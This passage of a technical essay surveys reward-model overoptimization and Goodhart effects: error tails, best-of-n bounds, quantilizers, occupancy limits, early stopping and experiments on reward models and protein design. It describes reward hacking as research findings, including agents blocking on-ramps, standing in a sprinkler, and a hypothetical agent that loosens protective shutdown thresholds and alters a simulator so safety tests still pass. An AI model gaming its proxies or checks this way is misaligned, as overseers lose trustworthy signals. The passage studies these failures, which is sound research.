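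Those models are now old, but measurements from 2026 mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the bulk of the score distribution is often skewed while its upper tail closely fits a normal curve. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But tails can change during optimization. When Zhang's group trained a policy to attack a reward model with meaningless token patterns, heavier upper tails appeared under a KL penalty. The attacked model's score kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell.

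Light tails in U may not be enough anyway. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model, using six recent reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. With normal scores, best-of-n sampling then improves at first and later gets worse. The highest score among the wrong answers catches up at roughly

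n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, this happens at about n = 260. Yano and colleagues also point out that a heavy tail in U does no harm if it comes from the correct answers. The effect of a heavy tail depends on which options make it up, and the distribution of U alone doesn't show this.

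### Problems with the premise

The weakest assumption in the positive results is that error is independent of value. It fails in the drug example, where the large errors occur only at lethal doses. Gao and colleagues found that true reward eventually falls under optimization, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the most likely explanation, although they mention that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

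Light tails guarantee little when the error is not independent of the true value. In the spiked proxy of Cross and colleagues, the error never exceeds 1, so its tail is as light as possible, yet strong optimization still leads to the worst state.

Researchers can measure the tail of U, but the tail of D may be different. Kwa and colleagues argue that if U is light-tailed then D very probably is too, because otherwise V would also have to be heavy-tailed and largely cancel D out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that such cancelling may happen in practice. If the proxy gives ordinary scores to some disastrous outcomes, V is hugely negative and D hugely positive for those outcomes, while U is ordinary. This seems quite plausible for a reward model with no disasters in its training data, and no sample of its scores would reveal it.

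Samples also give little information about rare outputs. A kind of output that the base policy produces once in 100,000 tries has an 85% chance of being absent from 16,000 responses, but training can still make it common. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* acknowledges that any prediction beyond the observed scores needs an assumption about the tail. A normal curve that fits 16,000 scores is evidence about best-of-n sampling for n in the thousands, but much weaker evidence about a policy that training has moved far from the base distribution.

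Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that nobody can know the tail of D, because nobody can write V down, and that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They therefore call for a limit on optimization. The first claim is right about extreme options, although people can measure D at ordinary options by judging them. The second is an unproven judgment, which they support by noting that a proxy leaves many aspects of an outcome unconstrained, so errors have many ways to grow. That is a reason to expect large errors somewhere, but whether an optimizer reaches them depends on how far it moves from the base distribution.

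## Limiting how far the optimizer moves from the data

If designers can control how far an optimizer moves from the base distribution, they can bound the error after optimization without assuming anything about the shape of V or the tails of D. They need only a small average error on the base distribution, which they can estimate by checking random options. The bound applies only to the average error over the options the optimizer might choose, and it weakens as the optimizer moves further.

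### From average error to error after selection

Let P be the base distribution, Q the distribution of options after optimization, and w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) the density ratio. An average under Q is an average under P with each option weighted by w, so

E_Q|D| = E_P[w × |D|].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Therefore

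E_Q|D| ≤ √(E_P[w²]) × s = s√(1 + χ²),

where s is the root-mean-square error on the base distribution and χ² = E_P[(w − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence between Q and P. This divergence is far more sensitive than KL divergence to options that optimization makes many times more likely. In the heavy-tailed example where the change in policy cost only 0.15 nats of KL divergence, χ² is about 100,000.

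In best-of-n sampling, the chance of picking an option x is at most the chance that x appears among the n samples, which is at most nP(x). The density ratio w therefore never exceeds n, so E_P[w²] is at most n, and the expected error is at most s√n. If no two options have the same proxy value, E_P[w²] is exactly n²/(2n − 1), which lowers the bound to about s√(n/2) for large n.

Errors can come close to this limit. Suppose U overrates one answer in 100 by 0.5 and is exactly right about the rest, so that s = 0.05. If the overrated answers have the highest scores, best-of-100 picks one of them 63% of the time, and the expected error is 0.32, compared with a bound of 0.35.

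The bound also applies to the spiked proxy of Cross and colleagues. In the one-dimensional example, s is about 0.012, so best-of-100 has an expected error of at most 0.12. Best-of-1,000,000 lands on the spike 95% of the time, but the bound is then above 8, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer caps the density ratio. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the options in the base distribution by U, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its base probability.

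A quantilizer's density ratio to the base distribution is 1/q for the options it keeps and 0 for the others. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution. If ordinary trading plans crash the market one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% crashes it at most one time in 10,000. No other rule that caps the density ratio at 1/q achieves a higher expected U, because the quantilizer gives the highest-scoring options as much probability as the cap allows.

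Designers don't need to know what the proxy omits. The post *When to use quantilization* describes true value as the proxy plus an omitted part that is never positive, so D, the proxy minus true value, is never negative. It argues that teachers may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If D averages 0.001 under the base distribution and q = 1%, the quantilizer's expected true value is at most 0.1 below its expected proxy value.

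The bound is much less useful when the omitted part can have either sign. Suppose ordinary actions have large downstream effects, good and bad, that nearly cancel on average. The average of D is then close to zero, but the average of |D|, which the bound would have to use, is large.

The cap also has to apply to whole plans, because an agent that quantilizes each of ten successive actions at q = 10% can make some sequences 10¹⁰ times more likely than they were under the base distribution.

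### Correlated proxies

A cap treats every kind of proxy alike, but designers may know how well U tracks V on the base distribution. The main theorem of *Correlated Proxies* uses this knowledge. Let r be the correlation between U and V under the base policy. Let g be the gain in average proxy reward from optimization and G the gain in average true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

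G ≥ [g − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

The proof uses the difference U − rV, with U and V rescaled to have mean zero and variance one under P. Under P, this difference has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from P to Q changes its mean by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Its mean under Q is g − rG, and solving for G gives the theorem.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound by finding the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy:

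G ≥ rg − √((1 − r²)(χ² − g²)).

The bound splits the true value V into a part proportional to the proxy U and a remainder uncorrelated with U. A proxy gain of g accounts for g² of the χ² divergence, so only the other χ² − g² can lower the remainder. χ² can therefore never be less than g².

With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations, the guaranteed true gains are:

| χ² | *Correlated Proxies* | Liu and colleagues |
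|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 25 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

At χ² = 25, true reward may be lower than it was before optimization. Both guarantees reach zero at χ² = g²/(1 − r²), which is about 21 here. With a correlation of 0.4, they would reach zero when χ² was 19% above its minimum.

Best-of-n sampling uses up this allowance quickly. If proxy scores are normal and r = 0.9, the tighter guarantee peaks at about 0.80 standard deviations when n = 8 and falls to zero between n = 50 and n = 60. If U and V are jointly normal, the actual gain is 1.28 at n = 8 and 2.0 at n = 50, and it keeps growing. The guarantee is lower because it also covers cases where V happens to be bad wherever the optimizer moves.

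Neither bound applies if the optimized policy visits states that the base policy never visits. The correlation does not constrain rewards in those states, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily low.

### Limiting where an agent goes

For an agent that acts over time, P and Q describe the states it visits and the actions it takes there, which researchers call its occupancy measure. The usual penalty in language-model training compares only the actions two policies would choose in the same state. *Correlated Proxies* uses a simulated diabetes patient to show why this can fail. To save money, an optimized policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

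The experiments cover five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewards high average speed, and an agent that optimizes it freely uses autonomous cars to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic flows faster. The pandemic proxy leaves out political costs, and the diabetes proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin. In the chatbot experiment, a large reward model stands in for true value and a small one serves as the proxy. In a simple grid world, a robot earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all its tomatoes appear watered. Median true rewards were as follows (higher is better):

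| Environment | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | Not run |
| Grid world | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

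For a chatbot that gives a single answer, limits on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. Policies trained with the occupancy limit outperformed the base policy in every environment, but in the pandemic simulation they achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that training on true reward did. These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the experimenters chose the strength of each penalty by its effect on true reward, which designers who rely on a proxy often can't measure so easily.

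Liu and colleagues instead chose r by searching for the value that gave the best worst-case reward, and they acknowledge that no principled method exists. In their experiments, policies trained against the worst-case reward had better worst-case results than those trained with the occupancy penalty, and similar true reward. They also found that the earlier method still let agents visit some states outside the base policy's range, because the network that estimated the density ratio was undertrained. Training it longer reduced these visits. The effectiveness of an occupancy limit therefore depends on how accurately w is estimated, and w is hardest to estimate for the rare states where accuracy matters most.

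### Coverage and the best number of samples

These bounds show when optimization improves on the base distribution, but not how close it gets to the best available option. The basic inequality also involves D(b), the error at the truly best option, and a proxy that badly underrates good options will miss them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) handles this by comparing the optimizer with a better distribution Q*. The coverage coefficient C is the average of Q*(x)/P(x) under Q*. If 1% of a language model's answers are good and Q* draws at random from those, C is 100.

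Every selection method provably has cases in which it loses at least ¼s√C in value relative to Q*. For example, divide the answers into C groups, each with probability 1/C. Let the proxy U give every answer the same score, and let the true value V equal U except in one group, where it is higher by s√C. The root-mean-square error is then s, but U doesn't show which group is better, so a method can only pick that group by chance, however many samples it draws.

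Best-of-n sampling doesn't always reach this limit. For values between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, its loss is at most

C/n + s√n.

As n grows, the first term shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good answer, but the second grows because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. With C = 100 and s = 0.001, the sum is 0.13 at n = 1,000, 0.09 at about n = 3,400 and 0.32 at n = 100,000. At the best n, the loss shrinks only as s^(2/3), so cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 reduces the loss by a factor of 100. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot achieve a better rate in general. Best-of-n does better if the largest value of Q*(x)/P(x) is small, but that maximum can be very large even when the average is modest.

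Another selection rule, InferenceTimePessimism, rejects every answer that scores below a cutoff and accepts any other answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. Because this probability grows only linearly with the score, a tiny group of top-scoring answers can't dominate the selection as it can in best-of-n. A parameter β controls how selective the rule is, and with the right β the loss is of order s√C. If β is fixed at that value, drawing more samples never pushes the loss above the guaranteed level. In tests on grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while the accuracy of this rule levelled off. But the right β is about s/√C, and designers may know neither s nor C.

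A simpler alternative is to draw n samples and pick one with probability proportional to e^(βU). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) finds that this softer choice reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor. Its regret analysis uses an error measure that equals the mean-square error at β = 0 and approaches the square of the largest error as β grows, so with harder selection, designers again need something closer to a uniform bound.

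### Stopping early

Designers can also limit how far the optimizer moves by stopping it partway. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) work out when to stop if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is at most θ. They represent each policy by its occupancy measure, which makes expected reward a linear function and the set of possible policies a shape with flat sides.

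If the optimizer moves at an angle φ to the proxy reward, the proxy rises at a rate proportional to cos φ. In the worst case, the true reward lies a further θ away, on the other side of the proxy, so it rises at a rate proportional to cos(φ + θ). This is positive only if φ + θ is below 90°, which means cos φ must be greater than sin θ. The optimizer should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate.

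The triangle from the discussion of wrong trade-offs illustrates the rule. In that example, V = 2a + b and U = a + 2b, with a + b ≤ 1 and neither amount negative, so the angle between V and U is 37° and sin θ = 0.6. An optimizer that starts from (0, 0) moves straight in the direction of U until it reaches the sloping side at (1/3, 2/3), where V = 1.33. From there it can increase U only by moving along the side towards (0, 1), which raises U at 0.32 of the steepest rate. The rule stops it there because 0.32 is less than 0.6. Without the rule, it would continue to (0, 1), where V = 1. The highest possible V is 2, so the rule prevents the decline in V but doesn't lead to the best option.

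The rule can also stop an optimizer that was doing well. If V had equalled U, stopping at the same point would have lost a sixth of the available value. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on 30,400 simulated cases, mostly in small grids, trees and random environments. Without the rule, true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

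If the true angle exceeds θ, the rule may give no protection. The angle depends on the rewards in every state, including states no one has judged. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that experts could help estimate it. But unlike error on the base distribution, which can be measured, a bound on the angle is still an assumption about V outside the data.

### Penalizing unfamiliar options

A limit on the whole distribution discourages all unusual options, including good ones. Pessimism instead lowers the score of each option by an amount that reflects how uncertain its score is. Suppose the lowered score L(x) never exceeds V(x). An optimizer that picks the option c with the highest L then satisfies

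V(c) ≥ L(c) ≥ L(b),

so its value loss is at most V(b) − L(b). The error at the chosen option has dropped out, and only the penalty at the truly best option matters. But L has to stay below V at every feasible option, which no one can verify from the training data alone.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty with a second network that they train to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. When the second network predicts the representation badly, they treat the answer as unfamiliar and subtract a penalty. They trained it on answers to grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and tested it on those, on harder maths (MATH-500) and on other reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). With 512 samples from a small language model, the accuracy of the selected answers was:

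| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks. But picking the most familiar answer without using the reward model did almost as well on the first benchmark and better on the other two, so much of the benefit came from relying less on a bad proxy. Yu and colleagues' proof that their method improves on best-of-n covers only a simplified linear setting. The penalty would also miss an option whose novelty the reward model's representation doesn't capture.

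### How much a proxy must convey

If nothing limits the optimizer, designers have to rely on the proxy itself. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues calculate a minimum for how much information about V it must then contain. They start by defining two baselines, for true values between −1 and 1:

- The contemporary value is the highest expected value of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or people's values. Running an untrained neural network is an example of such a policy.
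- The primordial value is the highest expected value that a fully capable agent can produce by maximizing an objective that contains no information about people's values.

They assume that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value well above it. An untrained robot falls over, whereas a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world. Performance is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold t that lies between the two baselines. To keep a fully capable agent at or above t, the proxy must contain at least

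(1/a) × [t log₂(t/z) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − z))]

bits of information about V. Here z is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that maximizing such an objective brings. The number a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that an agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face.

The factor 1/a arises because designers write the objective before they know which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose outcomes fall into 1/a classes and only one class will turn out to be attainable. The agent will pick the highest-scoring outcome in that class, so the proxy must be accurate for the highest-scoring outcomes in every class.

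With t = 0.5 and z = 0.001, the bracket comes to about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. That is only half a gigabyte of data, but a comparison between two options conveys at most one bit, so collecting it would take at least 4 billion comparisons.

Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket measures how hard it is to identify some safe outcome, which can be much easier than describing one in full. At t = 0.5, the bracket is only 9 bits if z is one in a million, and z would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion for the bracket to reach a terabyte.

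### Are the assumptions realistic?

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so judging one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This rules out the structure that made the earlier bounds possible, such as an additive V, where a few hundred exact judgments can determine the values of an enormous number of combinations.

A second version of the theorem lets designers generalize within known groups of outcomes. It assumes that value is constant within each group and independent between groups, which still excludes any rule that holds across groups, and *a* becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for small groups, but an agent could almost always reach some member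 of a very broad group, such as all the outcomes in which an energy grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt. With *a* close to 1, the minimum would be just a few bits. The strength of the theorem therefore depends on how finely outcomes must be divided before value is nearly constant within each group.

The theorem also assumes that people's values are independent of what is attainable. But people value many features of the present world, and an agent can often preserve these by leaving them alone. A designer could therefore use relatively few bits to give high scores to outcomes that keep the grid's current safety settings. Marklund and colleagues reply that designers can patch any particular failure once they know of it, but can't list every failure in advance. In their example, the proxy counts outages and the results of simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger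 protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Protecting the settings would block the first step, but other failures could remain.

The theorem covers only objectives that designers fix in advance and that score outcomes rather than actions. Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to learn people's preferences while the agent acts, although their theorem doesn't show that this would be enough.

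### Good results from limited capability

They also prove that even a proxy with very little information can be useful to a limited agent. The agent starts from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies and applies the Boltzmann optimizer to the proxy U with power λ. As λ increases from zero, the average true value V initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance of U and V among those policies. If U is a tiny positive multiple of V plus a large amount of independent noise, and the policies differ in true value, this covariance is positive on average, so some positive λ gives a higher expected value than the uniform choice.

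Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. It is weaker than the name suggests, since it establishes only that some proxy works at some pressure, not that a given proxy does, and the improvement may be tiny. Designers also can't use it to decide when to stop optimizing, and true value may collapse without warning, as with the spiked proxy.

### The price of staying close

The guarantees weaken when the optimizer finds options unlike any in the data, which is often the reason for using an optimizer. If the base distribution produces a certain plan with probability p and the optimizer always chooses that plan, then 1 + χ² equals 1/p, so the error is at most s/√p. For a new medical treatment that a model would propose once in a billion attempts, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 requires s below about 0.000003. If the model would never propose the treatment, no bound exists.

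Designers also can't verify such a small s by random checks. If they check m random options and U is right about all of them, they can be 95% confident that U is wrong about at most a fraction 3/m of the base distribution. Best-of-n then picks a wrongly scored option with probability at most 3n/m. After 3,000 checks with no errors, this bound is 1% for n = 10, but it rises to an uninformative 100% for n = 1,000. Random checks can justify selection among n options only when m is many times larger than n.

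Staying close to the base distribution helps only if that distribution is safe. A quantilizer with q = 1% makes any harmful plan in the base distribution 100 times more likely if the plan scores in the top 1%. Human behaviour may be a fairly safe base for tasks that people already do, because people rarely cause disasters when doing them. A language model's outputs are harder to defend as a safe base, because they may include harmful plans that no person would carry out.

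Even a very safe base can be too risky for a system that makes many decisions. If one base plan in a billion is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 1% may choose a disastrous plan as often as once in ten million decisions. At a million decisions a day, that would allow an average of one disaster every ten days.

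## What trained networks do outside their data and under optimization

The bounds so far allow a proxy to take almost any value outside the training region, but trained networks are more predictable. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error on the data, and this favours some functions over others even where there are no data. Experiments can therefore show which assumptions nearly hold in practice. They can also help explain a large error at the point the optimizer selects. That point may be far from the data, or the search may have found a rare error near the data.

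### Straight lines outside the data

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU networks on simple mathematical functions and examined their predictions outside the range of the data. Along any line leading away from the origin, the predictions became almost linear as soon as they left the data, and a linear fit always explained more than 99% of their variance. Every ReLU network becomes linear eventually because it has a finite number of linear pieces, but its structure doesn't require this to happen so early.

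Extrapolating in straight lines from the origin suits a V that is also straight along those lines. The networks extrapolated linear functions well under many training settings. With suitable settings, they also extrapolated the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which has a corner at zero but is straight in every direction away from it. They failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots.

Even when V is linear, the data have to cover every direction. When Xu and colleagues restricted some inputs to one sign, the errors became much larger. A proxy that is linear by design needs less data, because d options with independent features determine it everywhere. A ReLU network can bend at the origin, so their proof for very wide two-layer networks uses 2d well-chosen examples, a pair on opposite sides of the origin for each dimension.

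Suppose V(x) = x − x²/4, which peaks at x = 2, and people have judged options from 0 to 1. A network that matches V and its slope at x = 1, then continues in a straight line, gives these values:

| x | V | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −1.25 | 2.75 | 4.00 |

As in the earlier bound for short steps beyond the data, the error at distance h is at most Mh²/2, where M limits how fast the slope of V changes. But a rising line has no peak, so an optimizer of U picks the largest feasible x. In the example, it loses 0.25 if x can reach 3 and 2.25 if x can reach 5.

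Designers can change how a network extrapolates by changing its units. With units that square their input, two-layer networks extrapolated quadratics well, but four-layer networks, which compute polynomials of higher degree, did not. Choosing the right units requires knowing the form of V, and so does using the capacity bounds. Distance from the training data alone caused the failures in these experiments, since nobody was searching for inputs that the networks got wrong.

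### Drift toward a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern in networks that process images or text. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of input, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a small model to distinguish the test inputs from the training inputs. The more easily it could do so, the closer the network's predictions came to a constant. This constant was roughly the prediction that would minimize the training loss if the same prediction were used for every input. For squared error, that is the average of the training targets.

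Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the networks' later layers, so the fixed terms in each layer dominated the output. Those terms alone gave an output close to the best constant prediction.

The two findings probably differ because the inputs moved away from the data in different ways. Xu and colleagues made the inputs larger and larger in a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the kind of image or text the network received, and a new kind of image does not necessarily have larger pixel values.

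Drift toward a constant could make a proxy safer. In one of the tasks, a network predicted a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is −3.5, so when the network's predictions fall back to the averages, abstaining has the highest predicted reward. Similarly, if a value proxy gave every unfamiliar option an average score of 0.5 and the best familiar option 0.8, an optimizer would choose the familiar one. This works well if unfamiliar options are mostly mediocre or bad, but the optimizer would miss an unfamiliar option worth 0.95.

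There are two problems with relying on this. First, the comparison loss used to train most reward models has the same value whatever constant score a model gives, so the theory doesn't predict whether an unfamiliar answer would score high or low. Second, the experiments measured averages over whole test sets, but an optimizer can exploit a single exception. Kang and colleagues found that the pattern did not hold for adversarial inputs.

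### Errors that only a search finds

The changes that make an input adversarial can be too small for a person to notice, so V stays almost the same. In 2022, Gao and colleagues cited demonstrations of such inputs in "all kinds of neural networks", going back to 2013.

A network can seem smooth in ordinary tests even if small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can move its score a lot. As a simplified example, suppose a score depends on 10,000 pixels, and changing any one of them by 0.01 raises or lowers the score by 0.001, depending on the direction. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.1. If a search picks the direction that raises the score for each pixel, the effects add up to 10, which is 100 standard deviations above the average result of random changes.

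When distance is measured by the largest change in any pixel, this score has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1,000, though random changes would suggest about 10. A smoothness bound that used the lower figure would fail on inputs very close to the data. The failure comes from search, since the distance is tiny. But an adversarial input may also be extremely improbable under the base distribution, and then a limit on the density ratio would exclude it even though a limit on distance would not.

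### Reward models under optimization

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of how reward models fail under optimization pressure. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of V. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

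Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The gain in gold score closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The whole gain is gone at twice the peak's d in the first case and about 2.7 times in the second. In KL divergence, these are factors of 4 and 7.4. For example, if best-of-n peaked at 3 nats (n of about 54), it would be back at its starting level at 12 nats, when n is about 440,000.

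Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The gold score rose and fell gradually, unlike in the spike example, where true value collapsed with little warning. This suggests the errors of these reward models were spread over many answers rather than concentrated in a few. Gao and colleagues warn that the trends might break down for systems capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

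Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance, but above that number, proxies of all sizes improved with more data. Training on four times as many comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones four times, which had no benefit. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies.

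*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data do not distinguish between the two formulas. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length when they extrapolated. Answer quality is not a simple function of length, so limiting capacity does not by itself make extrapolation safer.

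Aouad and colleagues (2026) updated these results with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. This peak was nearly linear in √(log M). For the smallest proxies, that fit explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M.

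The exact formula is less certain than those figures make it look, because log M also explained 99.0%. Either way, the returns on extra data diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by 40%, and raising it another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons. The pattern also held, though slightly less tightly, when the experimenters added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

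Designers could reach these peaks if they knew when to stop optimizing. Aouad and colleagues found the best n by looking at the gold score, which corresponds to knowing V. The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

Gao and colleagues favour the explanation that answers leave the training distribution. This is plausible for reinforcement learning, which can produce text that the original policy would almost never write, so both distance from the training data and search contribute to its failures. Best-of-n, however, only selects among answers from the original policy, and the proxy was trained on that policy's answers. Best-of-n's failures are therefore mostly due to search, which picks rare answers that the proxy overrates. The same rise and fall would occur if scores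 varied more among wrong answers than among right ones, as in the tail measurements of Yano and colleagues.

### Proteins designed far from the data

In protein design, researchers can make the optimizer's choice and measure it, so no second model has to stand in for V. Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, worked with GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. Their training data covered nearly all variants with one or two mutations. They used these data to train four types of model:

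- a linear model, which adds up the effects of individual mutations;
- a fully connected network;
- convolutional networks, which look for patterns along the protein sequence;
- a graph network, which also takes the protein's three-dimensional structure into account.

Fahlberg and colleagues also trained 100 convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks agreed closely on variants with up to two mutations, but they diverged more as the number of mutations grew, and some of their predictions became too extreme to be credible. Much of what they predicted far from the training data therefore depended on the random starting weights. The researchers combined the networks into two ensembles, one that used the median prediction and a more cautious one that used the 5th percentile.

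The researchers then searched for high-scoring sequences with 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 mutations. They kept 41 varied designs for each model and number of mutations, nearly 2,000 in total, and had yeast cells produce them. They measured whether each protein appeared on the cell surface, which usually requires it to fold properly, and whether it bound to antibodies.

All the models produced working proteins with five and ten mutations, but success fell sharply beyond ten. At five or ten mutations, nearly all designs from the linear model and the fully connected network bound better than the natural protein. The individual convolutional networks and the graph network produced few strong binders at ten mutations. Some of their designs with up to 50 mutations still folded but did not bind to antibodies.

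Selecting a model by ordinary accuracy tests would have led to the wrong choice. On a separate set of variants with up to four mutations, the linear model predicted notably worse than the others, and the graph network was the best at identifying the top 100 of 121,174 four-mutation variants. Yet the linear model was among the best at designing strong binders with five and ten mutations. The test set covered four positions whose mutations interact strongly, which is the hardest case for an additive model. The linear model's designs combined mutations that were each beneficial alone, and those apparently interacted little enough for their effects to add up.

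Both search and distance contributed to the failures. At ten mutations, an individual convolutional network produced few strong binders, while ensembles of these networks did as well as the linear model. Distance and training data were the same, so the individual networks' failures must have come largely from errors peculiar to each network, which the search exploited and the ensembles reduced. At 20 mutations the ensembles mostly failed too, which suggests that the networks shared some errors. The cautious ensemble produced the most distant design that still bound to antibodies, which had 20 mutations and bound much more weakly than the natural protein.

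The measurements used for training were also a problem. Several of the best designs gave a stronger binding signal than the natural protein, but their affinity, the standard measure of how tightly a protein binds, was not significantly different. Fahlberg and colleagues suspect that the original data partly reflected how slowly the protein releases the antibody, and that the models learned to improve this instead of affinity. If so, more accurate extrapolation would not have corrected the mismatch, because the optimizer was already improving what the data measured.

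Results on other molecules also suggest that additive structure is a fair approximation. In *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design*, a purely additive model explained between 59% and 82% of the variance in brightness among unseen variants of fluorescent proteins. The remaining 18% to 41%, apart from any measurement noise, is too much for the additive bounds to usefully limit the worst case. Any guidance is still valuable, because one of the proteins has about 10¹¹⁰ variants with 48 mutations, and perhaps only one in 100 billion of them works.

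*Experimental exploration of a ribozyme neutral network* reports that a model trained mostly on variants with few mutations could also predict distant variants of a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction. Interactions among small numbers of mutations, averaged over many backgrounds, accounted for most of the differences between variants. This suggests that distance from the training data matters less when the true function has simple structure.

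### Values trained into language models

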